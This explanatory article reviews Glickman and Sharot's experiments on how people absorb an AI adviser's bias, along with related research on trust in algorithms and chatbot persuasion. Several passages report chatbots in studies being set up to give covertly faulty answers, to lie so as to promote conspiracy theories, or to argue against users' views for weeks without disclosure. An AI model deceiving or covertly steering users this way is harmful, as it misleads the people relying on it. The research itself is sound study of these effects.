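# Tali Sharot's argument that AI's perceived authority amplifies users' biases

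## The argument and the ideas behind it

Tali Sharot, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Moshe Glickman, a psychologist, argue that people pick up an AI system's biases more readily than another person's. They give two main reasons. AI systems answer more consistently than people do, so any bias in their answers is easier to learn. People also often expect an AI to judge better than a person would, so they give its answers more weight. If both reasons hold, a small bias in the data people supply to a model can come back to the model's users larger than it started. Researchers call this growth "bias amplification", whether it occurs as the bias passes from people's data to a model or from a model to its users.

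Sharot directs the Affective Brain Lab at University College London and is on the faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Much of her research is about how emotion and motivation influence what people believe. Glickman was a postdoctoral fellow in her lab and is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan University. His research includes how working with AI affects human thinking.

Glickman and Sharot make the argument in two papers from 2024. In *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*, a review published online in *Current Opinion in Psychology* in September, they argue that learning from AI resembles learning from other people but may be faster and more efficient. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December, reports experiments with 1,401 participants on tasks that ranged from judging faces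 to guessing who works as a financial manager.

### Bias, noise and signal

Glickman and Sharot define bias as a systematic error in judgements. Where the answers are numbers, they subtract the truth from each answer and average the differences, keeping the plus and minus signs:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (answer − truth)

Noise is the random scatter in a set of judgements. It cancels out when errors are averaged over many cases, but bias does not. The average absolute error ignores whether each guess is too high or too low, so it combines noise and bias. Someone who guesses 10 points too high on half the cases and 10 points too low on the other half has an average absolute error of 10 and a bias of zero. Someone who always guesses 10 points too high has the same average absolute error but a bias of 10.

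The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the consistent pattern in an adviser's answers with their random scatter. A consistent pattern counts as signal whether or not it is accurate, so a reliable tendency to guess too high is also signal. This is why the ratio matters for the spread of bias.

### Why people might learn faster from AI

Glickman and Sharot coin the term "hyper learning" and offer three reasons why it can occur. AI has a high signal-to-noise ratio, it can process more data than a person and so generate persuasive arguments, and people perceive it as having superior knowledge in some domains. They write that people adopt biases from AI more quickly and that AI often persuades them more easily, but that people also learn new problem-solving strategies from it.

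The experimental paper relies on *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about the scatter in human judgement, for its claim about consistency. Glickman and Sharot write that a trained AI system's judgements tend to scatter less. In a hypothetical case, two advisers estimate percentages, and both are 15 points too high on average. If one adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the other's have a standard deviation of 30, their signal-to-noise ratios, calculated as bias divided by standard deviation, are 3 and 0.5.

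A person who can check the answers against the truth can estimate each adviser's lean by averaging the misses. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. After 25 answers it is 1 point for the steady adviser and 6 for the erratic one. The person can then place the steady adviser's lean between about 13 and 17 points, but the erratic adviser's only between about 3 and 27. A single answer from the steady adviser is better evidence of a lean than all 25 from the erratic one, because the single answer is three standard errors from zero and the average of the 25 is only two and a half.

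Real users rarely know the correct answer, so they compare the adviser's answers with their own, which also scatter. If the user's scatter is 20 points, the standard errors after 25 answers become roughly 4 points for the steady adviser and 7 for the other, and the steady adviser's advantage shrinks from sixfold to less than twofold. Consistency still helps, but how much depends on how noisy the user's own answers are. The comparison also doesn't show whether the user or the adviser is wrong. A user who trusts the adviser will attribute the gap to their own misjudgement and start correcting for it, and so could come to share the adviser's bias without noticing it.

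The same reasoning applies to good advice. A steady adviser who is right is easier to learn from than an erratic one, and people who work with an accurate AI become more accurate. Glickman and Sharot say that amplification occurs only if a bias already exists in the system.

The point about persuasive arguments applies to systems that argue, such as chatbots, and has little relevance to a classifier that returns a one-word verdict. Participants in the face and moving-dot experiments saw answers without reasoning, so those experiments can provide evidence about consistency and perceived knowledge but little about persuasion.

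In the review, the two authors write that AI "is perceived (in some domains) to have superior knowledge compared to humans". In the experimental paper, they consider what follows if people see AI as superior. "Perceived authority" is a paraphrase of this wording. It means a person's belief that an AI judges better than people do, whether or not it does. It does not imply that the AI has official standing or that people obey it.

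The qualification about domains is warranted. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch another agent decide which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern. The agent was presented as either "another person" or a "robot", and both performed identically. Participants rated the robot's confidence in its choices at 54 on a 100-point scale and the person's at 46, and they judged the robot more competent. The competence gap reappeared when the task was to decide which of two countries has the larger population. In a further experiment, participants revised their choices more often after advice from a "computer algorithm" than from a person.

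When the task was to name the emotion on a face, the difference in competence ratings disappeared. This matters for Sharot and Glickman's first experiment, which also uses faces. But their participants see twelve faces for half a second and judge the average mood. That is at least partly a test of quick perception, and people do seem to think machines are better than humans at that.

Colombatto and Fleming also tested where such impressions come from. They showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then made the two perform equally. Participants still attributed more confidence to the one with the better record. The difference was small, about 59 versus 55, but it indicates that earlier beliefs about accuracy affect how people later interpret identical behaviour.

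### When adopting a bias is rational

How far should someone move towards an adviser's answer? A standard rule in statistics, inverse-variance weighting, gives more weight to the source with the smaller typical error. If *s* is the person's own typical error and *a* is the error they believe the adviser makes, the adviser's weight is

w = s² / (s² + a²)

and the person's own answer gets the rest. The rule gives the smallest expected squared error as long as the two sources err independently and neither leans.

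In another invented case, a person thinks their own typical error is 20 points. If they believe that an AI's typical error is 10, the rule gives the AI a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. If they believe that the adviser is no better than they are, with an error of 20, the weight is 0.5. A hidden bias of 15 points in the advice would move their final answer by 12 points with the first weight and by 7.5 with the second. The advice is the same, so the extra 4.5 points come entirely from what the person believes about its source.

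This is the sense in which Glickman and Sharot write that, for people who perceive AI as superior, learning its bias "can be considered perfectly rational". The person has followed a sensible procedure and has no reason to suspect a bias. They may even become more accurate. If the AI's answers really do scatter by only 10 points around the 15-point bias, a person who gives them a weight of 0.8 cuts their own typical error from 20 points to about 15, while their bias rises from zero to 12. Their answers are closer to the truth on average, but they now share a bias that will not average out over many cases or many users of the same system.

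"Rational" here means that the person gives the AI's answer the right weight given their belief about its accuracy, whether or not that belief is true. In the example, the person took the AI's typical error to be 10 points. Counting the AI's lean, it is about 18, and the right weight would have been about 0.55. The person's mistake was in estimating the AI's accuracy, so better information about its errors would correct it without changing how the person reasons.

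In the weighting example, someone sees an answer and makes a single decision about how far to move toward it. Sharot and Glickman care more about a slower change, in which the answers people give before seeing the AI's response to each case drift over many cases. It is unclear from the argument as stated whether perceived authority governs the single decision and consistency governs the drift, or whether each contributes to both.

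### Earlier research on trust in algorithms

Psychologists used to worry about the opposite problem, that people relied too little on statistical formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that formulas outperformed human judges. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. People often still chose not to use them, and in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey investigated when this happens.

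In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the studies, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

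Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the reverse under different conditions in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. Similar gaps appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to rely less on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people.

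These weights are lower than the invented ones above. Logg and colleagues note that someone advised by one randomly chosen person should usually move half way toward the advice, and that people tend to move only 30 to 35% of the way. At weights of 0.45 and 0.30, a hidden bias of 15 points would shift people's answers by 6.75 and 4.5 points. In the photograph experiment the advice was nearly perfect, so the extra trust made participants more accurate. Sharot and Glickman worry about the effect of the same trust when the advice is biased.

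The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control groups of the 2015 studies, who had not seen either forecaster's record, chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see one make mistakes. If that is right, perceived authority should matter most where mistakes are hard to see, as when an AI has a small, consistent bias on a question with no known correct answer. However, the preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Glickman and Sharot cite the work on appreciation in support of their premise and the work on aversion as evidence against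 it.

Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane also argued, in *How AI can distort human beliefs* (*Science*, 2023), that generative AI in particular might plant biases in its users. An accompanying statement from Trinity College Dublin, *Generative AI models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes in their users*, described children as especially vulnerable because they are more easily influenced and more likely to treat technology as human. It called for swift research to measure how generative models affect people's beliefs. Glickman and Sharot took up the concern about children. They also wrote that no experiment had yet tested the possibility of a full circle, in which biased people produce biased AI, which then leaves people more biased than before.

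## The face and moving-dot experiments

Glickman and Sharot tested the whole feedback loop by having one group of people train a model that then advised another group. They needed a task with known right answers on which people err slightly more often in one direction, so they had people judge the mood of a crowd.

### The face task

On each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set of 50 blends between a sad and a happy expression, numbered from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy). For each array of 12, the researchers made a second array by subtracting each face's number from 51, so exactly half of the arrays were more sad on average. Bias in this task is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

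The first 50 participants worked alone and answered "more sad" on 53.08% of arrays. The figure fell from 56.72% in the first block of trials to 51.87% after that, so people seem to have corrected themselves with practice. A neural network trained on their answers was much more biased, choosing "more sad" about 65% of the time, because relying on the bias in their noisy answers improved its predictions.

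A new group of 50 then judged 150 arrays alone, as a baseline, and 300 more with the network as adviser. They answered first, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then switch. This procedure gives two measures. A decision change is a switch made after seeing the network's answer. Learned bias is a shift in the answers people give before they see the network's answer to that array, so copying that answer cannot produce it.

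Participants switched their answers on 32.72% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of trials where it agreed. In a supplementary experiment, people who could switch but had no adviser did so on 3.97% of trials.

The learned bias built up slowly. Participants answered "more sad" on 49.9% of arrays at baseline and on an average of 56.3% while working with the AI. That share rose from 50.72% in the first block with the AI to 61.44% in the sixth and last. Like the first group, these participants had begun with a small bias towards "more sad" and lost it during the baseline trials. When the AI advised them, the bias returned and became much larger than it had been at the start.

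Glickman and Sharot also ran a chain without AI. Fifty people viewed 100 arrays alongside the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. Another 50 people received their answers as advice. This group answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time at baseline and 51.45% with advice. The difference was not significant (P = 0.48), and the figure did not rise significantly over the blocks. These participants changed their answers in 11.27% of the trials where the adviser disagreed, about a third of the rate with the AI.

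### Separating the advice from its label

The AI and human advisers gave different answers, and participants knew which kind of adviser they had. To separate the effects of these two differences, Glickman and Sharot recruited two more groups of 50 and swapped the labels. One group saw the AI's answers but believed they came from another participant, while the other saw human answers and believed they came from an AI. (One sentence in the article's main text describes this last group wrongly, but the Methods section describes it correctly.) In the table, "input" is the actual source of the advice and "label" is the source participants believed it had. The learned bias in the first and last rows is the difference between the reported averages with advice and at baseline.

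| Input | Label | Learned bias (percentage points) | Decision changes when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.72% |
| AI | Human | 3.85 | 16.84% |
| Human | AI | 2.49 | 31.84% |
| Human | Human | 0.85 | 11.27% |

The researchers used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of the input and the label. Each factor's F statistic shows how much of the variation in results it accounts for, relative to the unexplained variation. For decision changes, the label had a far larger effect (F = 76.30) than the input (F = 7.05), though both were significant. Averaged over the two kinds of input, people switched about 32% of the time under the AI label and 14% under the human label. People who saw human answers under an AI label switched almost as often as people who saw the AI's own answers.

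For learned bias, by contrast, the input had a significant main effect (F = 9.45, P = 0.002) and the label did not. Averaged over the two labels, people picked up about 5.1 points of bias from the AI's answers and 1.7 from the human ones. So beliefs about the adviser mostly determined whether people gave way on a particular array, while the adviser's actual answers mattered more for how far their own judgement drifted. Glickman and Sharot similarly write that participants learned the bias "primarily due to the characteristics of the AI's judgements".

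The label seems to have had some effect on learning. The average learned bias was 4.4 points under the AI label and 2.4 under the human label, a gap more than half as large as the one between the inputs. The label's effect also changed over the blocks (label-by-time interaction, P = 0.026). The two groups that received the AI's answers began almost level, at 50.72% and 50.5% "more sad". By the last block, those who knew that the adviser was an AI had reached 61.44%, and those who thought it was a person had reached 55.28%. The group that saw human answers under an AI label rose from 49.0% to 54.6%, which is about as far as the advice itself leaned. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest main effect of the label.

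The four groups were also not perfectly matched. Glickman and Sharot recruited the two groups with swapped labels for additional rounds of the experiment, and they do not describe randomly assigning people among all four groups. The group that saw human answers under an AI label was about five years younger on average than the others. The mismatch probably matters little for the large effect on switching, but it makes the smaller differences in learned bias somewhat less certain.

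### What the AI label conveyed

The AI's accuracy did little to justify the extra deference. When the researchers tested it on new arrays, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people whose answers had trained it. Glickman and Sharot suggest that the label worked because participants may have thought that AI was better than people at the task. This is plausible, given Colombatto and Fleming's results on quick visual judgements, but Glickman and Sharot do not report asking participants to compare AI with people. Their Methods section describes one question about perceived accuracy, which participants in the moving-dot task answered for each of three algorithms.

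Another problem is that the instructions described only the AI as trained. Participants under the AI label expected advice from "an AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task". Those under the human label expected it from "another participant who already performed the task", which suggests a stranger with no more experience than their own. The results fit perceived authority, but some of the label's effect may come from ordinary respect for training, prompted by the word "trained". A human adviser introduced as a trained judge of facial expressions might have prompted just as much switching.

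Other experiments have found little or no difference between the labels. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants classified faces as real or synthetic with guidance supposedly from either a human or an AI. They followed both kinds to a similar degree, and were more likely to follow correct guidance whatever its source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, examines data from Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022). Lay participants in that study received the same advice under a human or an AI label, and updated their beliefs in similar ways under both.

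These results don't fit well with the doubling of the switching rate in the face task or the label effect that Logg and colleagues found. The tasks and the descriptions of the advisers differ, and people's expectations of AI vary with the kind of judgement. The label effect may therefore not be the same size in other tasks as in the face task.

### The moving-dot task

In the face task, the AI's bias came from people. The second experiment tested what happens when an AI has a bias that its users do not share, and whether people learn good judgement from an AI the same way they learn bias.

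The 120 participants watched 100 white dots for one second and estimated the percentage that moved from left to right. The true figure varied between 6% and 96%, with an average of about 50%. After 30 trials alone, participants completed 30 with each of three algorithms, in an order that varied between people. Glickman and Sharot wrote the algorithms' behaviour by hand so that they could control the errors:

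- The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage.
- The biased algorithm guessed too high by between 0 and 49 points, and by about 25 on average.
- The noisy algorithm gave the correct percentage plus random error, with a standard deviation of about 28 points.

The biased and noisy algorithms had nearly the same average absolute error, at 24.96 and 25.33 points.

On each trial, participants made their own estimate and then divided the weight between themselves and the AI before they saw its answer. If *w* is the weight they gave themselves, the joint decision was

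joint decision = *w* × (own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (AI's estimate)

In the researchers' example, a participant estimates 53%, the AI estimates 73%, and the participant gives their own estimate a weight of 40%. The joint decision is 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65%. Participants set the weight before seeing the AI's estimate, so they had to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm from earlier trials. The weight corresponds to switching in the face task. Learned bias is again a change in the estimates people make on their own at the start of each trial.

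At baseline, participants' estimates were too high by an average of 0.62 points, not significantly different from zero. The average rose to 2.66 with the biased algorithm. It was 1.26 with the accurate algorithm and 1.15 with the noisy one, neither significantly above baseline. In a follow-up, 50 new participants worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5.03 points and grew by about one point per block. Even so, they adopted only about a fifth of the algorithm's 25-point bias.

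The accurate algorithm reduced people's average absolute error from 15.03 points at baseline to 13.48. Another 50 people, who worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks, cut their error by an average of 3.55 points, and the gain grew from block to block. These improvements also appeared in estimates participants gave before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they had learned something about the task itself. This supports the claim that people learn from AI whether doing so improves or worsens their judgement.

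People who worked with the biased algorithm were about as accurate overall as they had been at baseline, with an average absolute error of 14.73 points, but their answers now leaned to the right.

### How much influence people noticed

At the end of the main moving-dot experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point more influential than the biased one, and the biased and noisy algorithms about the same. Yet only the biased algorithm had shifted their estimates in a consistent direction.

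Glickman and Sharot compared these ratings with two measures of actual influence. For the first, they divided the increase in bias by baseline bias, and the reduction in error by baseline error. For the second, they standardised each person's results across the three algorithms. By both measures, the biased algorithm made people more biased about as much as the accurate one made them more accurate. They concluded that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

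The comparison is uncertain because a shift in bias and a drop in error are different quantities. The first measure also divides by a baseline bias that averaged only 0.62 points, and ratios with such small denominators can vary widely. When rating how much each algorithm influenced them, participants may also have counted the weight they deliberately gave it, not just any drift in their own estimates. The ratings do show that people reported relatively little influence from an algorithm that had measurably changed their judgement. Glickman and Sharot also state in their abstract that being unaware of the AI's influence leaves people more susceptible to it, but these experiments did not test that claim because none of them varied how much participants knew about the influence.

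### Was it the AI's consistency?

The AI in the face task was both more consistent and more biased than the human advisers. Its answers leaned about 15 points towards "more sad", while the human answers leaned about 5. The effect of input on learned bias fits Glickman and Sharot's argument, in their review, that consistency speeds learning, but it could also come from the AI's greater bias.

The AI's lean was therefore roughly three times as large, and so was the bias people learned from it (5.1 points against 1.7). In both cases people took on about a third of the adviser's lean. On these averages, the size of the lean could account for the whole effect of input, without any contribution from consistency. The estimates for human advice are imprecise, so consistency may still have contributed, but the experiment can't show that it did.

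Participants believed the human adviser was one person, but the adviser's 300 answers came from 50 people, six from each. A real colleague may have a consistent bias that someone who works with them for long enough could learn. Pooling answers from 50 people averages their individual biases together and makes them vary from trial to trial. The experiment therefore compares an AI with a mix of people, and does not directly test the claim that people adopt an AI's bias more readily than another person's.

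The researchers had full control over the advice in the moving-dot task, but they did not include an algorithm that was both biased and noisy. The biased algorithm always erred in the same direction, and the noisy one had no overall bias for people to learn. A direct test of consistency would compare two algorithms that both guess 25 points too high on average, one with little scatter and one with a lot. If people learned the bias faster from the more consistent algorithm, consistency would have to be the reason.

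*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) varied the bias and noise in advice separately, though with simulated people. In the model, four officers on patrol meet 1,000 residents, form a belief about whether each is guilty, receive advice and decide whether to detain them. The researchers ran every combination of nine levels of bias and three levels of noise 50 times. Noise reduced the effect of biased advice, especially when the bias was extreme.

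That fits the idea that steady advice spreads bias more effectively. However, the model draws an officer's initial belief about each resident from a preset distribution, so a bias learned from earlier advice cannot build up. The model covers how noise affects single decisions, and the result depends on how Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied chose to represent the effect of noisy advice on beliefs. They did not test whether real people learn a steady bias faster than an erratic one of the same size.

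### What people learned and how long it lasted

The drift towards "more sad" has at least two possible explanations. The AI may have changed how participants saw the faces or weighed the expressions. Or participants who trusted the AI may have concluded that most arrays in this experiment were sad, and guessed "more sad" when they were unsure. That belief would have been false, but they might have had no reason to apply it to faces elsewhere. Both explanations would raise the share of "more sad" answers, so that figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

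Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they don't know how long the bias lasts. Participants in the face task received advice until the end, so they never went back to working alone. The moving-dot results offer weak evidence that the effect can fade. In two of the three orders, participants used the noisy algorithm immediately after the biased one, yet the average bias with the noisy algorithm was only 1.15 points. But participants knew they had switched algorithms, and the noisy algorithm's answers centred on the truth, which may have helped to correct them.

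Experiments that withdraw the AI's help partway through give a better test. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants judge whether images of fictitious tissue samples showed a disease, first 60 images with AI suggestions and then 25 without. Vicente and Matute report that in an earlier study with a similar task, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after its help ended. People could do the task well alone, and the AI's errors were noticeable. A bias learned from an AI can therefore outlast its advice, at least in that task.

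## Does perceived authority matter with chatbots and expert users?

The AI advisers in the face and moving-dot tasks gave answers without reasons. A chatbot also gives reasons, so people may change their minds because the reasons are good, whatever they think of the source. Researchers can separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of perceived authority by keeping the messages the same and changing who participants believe wrote them.

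### The same arguments under different labels

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. In their closing comments, 45% of the participants given the expert label described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

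Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded people with facts and evidence, and that its being an AI added nothing. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade people because people think AI knows better. It is weaker evidence against authority in general, because the study compared the AI with an expert, whereas the human adviser in the face task was only another participant. If people respect an AI about as much as an expert, and both more than a stranger, the AI and expert labels would work equally well even if authority mattered a great deal. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result does not mean source effects never matter.

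*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with humans who had no obvious authority on the subject. The 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and endorsed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some debated the theory with a chatbot labelled as AI, and others with the same chatbot, which they believed was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted about the fire department. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human labels, and it barely changed in the control group. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would reduce confidence more. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the gap.

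The AI label nearly halved the effect of the conversation here, whereas in the face task it had roughly doubled the rate at which people switched their answers. Some of the difference may come from the design. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, so those who remained under the human labels may have been unusually trusting.

An AI label can also increase persuasion for reasons other than authority. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Participants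 seem to have argued less because they saw no point in it, which doesn't require believing that the AI is wise.

The content of the messages has a more consistent effect. The experiments in *Just the Facts*, a 2026 paper on conspiracy beliefs, changed one feature of the chatbot at a time. The chatbot's effect on people's beliefs dropped sharply only when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A version that offered relevant facts with no instruction to persuade lowered confidence in the conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version.

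This fits Glickman and Sharot's point about persuasive arguments, as does *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. In one of their experiments, AI systems shifted political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers then made an AI write at human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

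Persuasive arguments can therefore spread errors as well as correct them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.

### Trust and faulty answers

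Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an appealing wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the appealing wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

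People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They consulted it on only slightly more than half of the questions. If it made no difference on the others, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were faulty.

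The experiment randomized which answers were faulty, so it shows that the faulty answers caused mistakes. Shaw and Nave also report that people who consulted the chatbot followed its faulty answers about 80% of the time. Many of them would have reached the appealing wrong answer without help, so that figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, and the drop in accuracy is a better measure of it.

The evidence about trust is correlational. Shaw and Nave did not vary participants' trust in AI, but measured it with a three-item scale after the puzzles. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. We would expect this if perceived authority matters, and trust may have led people to follow the chatbot. But relying on the chatbot, with no feedback on their answers, may also have led people to report more trust. A third factor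 could have produced both, although trust correlated only weakly with reasoning ability and with enjoyment of effortful thinking. Ballot and colleagues similarly found that, among people who knew they were debating an AI, those who rated AI above humans for such discussions changed their minds more. They also asked for these ratings afterwards, and they note that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

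Shaw and Nave say perceived authority likely influences cognitive surrender, but they do not test this. A test would give everyone the same faulty answers and vary what people believed about the chatbot, as Glickman and Sharot did when they swapped the labels in the face task.

In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. The chatbot's faulty answers still lowered their accuracy, although Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion suggests that seeing it fail should have made people less willing to rely on it.

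All of this concerns whether people adopt an answer to the question in front of them. It corresponds to decision changes in the face task and does not test learned bias. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) make a similar distinction in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, between one-off deference to a chatbot and cases in which the belief persists and keeps guiding what the person thinks and does.

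### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Radiologists in an experiment by Alex Moehring and colleagues made too little use of algorithmic advice, like the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' research. Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring, a fellow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, about the experiment in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. More than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI trained on roughly 250,000 images. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most could have improved by copying it, but on average its help did not change their accuracy.

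The radiologists moved towards the AI's assessments, but not far enough. They acted as if the AI was less accurate than it was, which Moehring calls "AI neglect". They also treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second mistake matters because inverse-variance weighting assumes that the two sources err independently. If *ρ* is the correlation between the person's errors and the adviser's, the best weight for the adviser becomes

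w = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa)

where *s* and *a* are again the typical errors of the person and the adviser. Suppose the person's typical error is 20 points, the AI's is 10 and the correlation is 0.5. The best weight for the AI rises from 0.8 to 1, so the person should simply adopt its answer. If the person is the one with the error of 10 and the AI has the error of 20, the best weight falls from 0.2 to 0. A person who still gives the AI 0.2 ends up slightly less accurate than they would have been alone. The radiologists' results had the same shape. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, but when it was uncertain they did worse than with no AI at all.

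Moehring also worked on an experiment in which human fact-checkers gave an AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. People can therefore give an AI's advice little weight without having a low opinion of the AI.

The kind of judgement matters as well as the user. Hedrih (2023), in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, reports two experiments by Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini. In the first, 177 people estimated the number of dots in an image, then saw two other estimates, one labelled as an AI's and the other as a person's. One of these estimates was about 15% too high and the other about 15% too low. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate more often and said they thought it was more accurate. In the second, 102 people judged which concepts suited an ambiguous picture, and the supposed human influenced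 them more than the supposed AI. Glickman and Sharot's moving-dot task is close to the first experiment, so they tested their argument in the kind of task where people are readiest to think that AI is superior.

Discounting an AI's advice would also limit how far a biased AI could move any single answer, but it might protect people less against gradually learning the AI's bias. In the face task, people who thought the AI's answers came from a person switched much less often, yet still picked up a bias of nearly four points.

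### Eight weeks of covert argument

If steady exposure is enough to shift people's judgement without their noticing, a chatbot that pushes one view for weeks should have a large effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people, which they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

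The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations.

The result is a serious problem for any general claim that unnoticed, repeated influence from AI is powerful, but less so for the narrower claim about learning from consistent answers. Participants in the face task saw 300 answers to the same question in one session, whereas the covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9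 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If the open conversation's 21-point effect faded in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain, which is still more than the covert chatbot achieved, but by a much smaller margin.

*Just the Facts* found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people are more susceptible when they are unaware of an AI's influence. Neither result supports extending that idea to political argument, although neither experiment tests the effect of awareness alone in a task like Glickman and Sharot's.

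Political opinions may be harder for an AI to shift than quick visual judgements. A person who has seen twelve faces for half a second has little to go on and no stake in the answer. People often have reasons and loyalties behind their opinions about economic policy, and years of practice at defending them. An AI also can't seem more accurate than they are when there is no agreed right answer. But stubbornness cannot be the whole explanation, because one open conversation moved the same kind of opinion by 21 points. People will change such views when they hear a sustained argument, and occasional remarks over eight weeks may not amount to a sustained argument.

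Another difference is that the AI in the face task was biased in the same direction as people initially were, towards "more sad", while the covert chatbot argued against its users' views. The field experiment therefore measured persuasion, and did not test what happens when a chatbot repeatedly supports what its user already thinks.

### Influence through agreement

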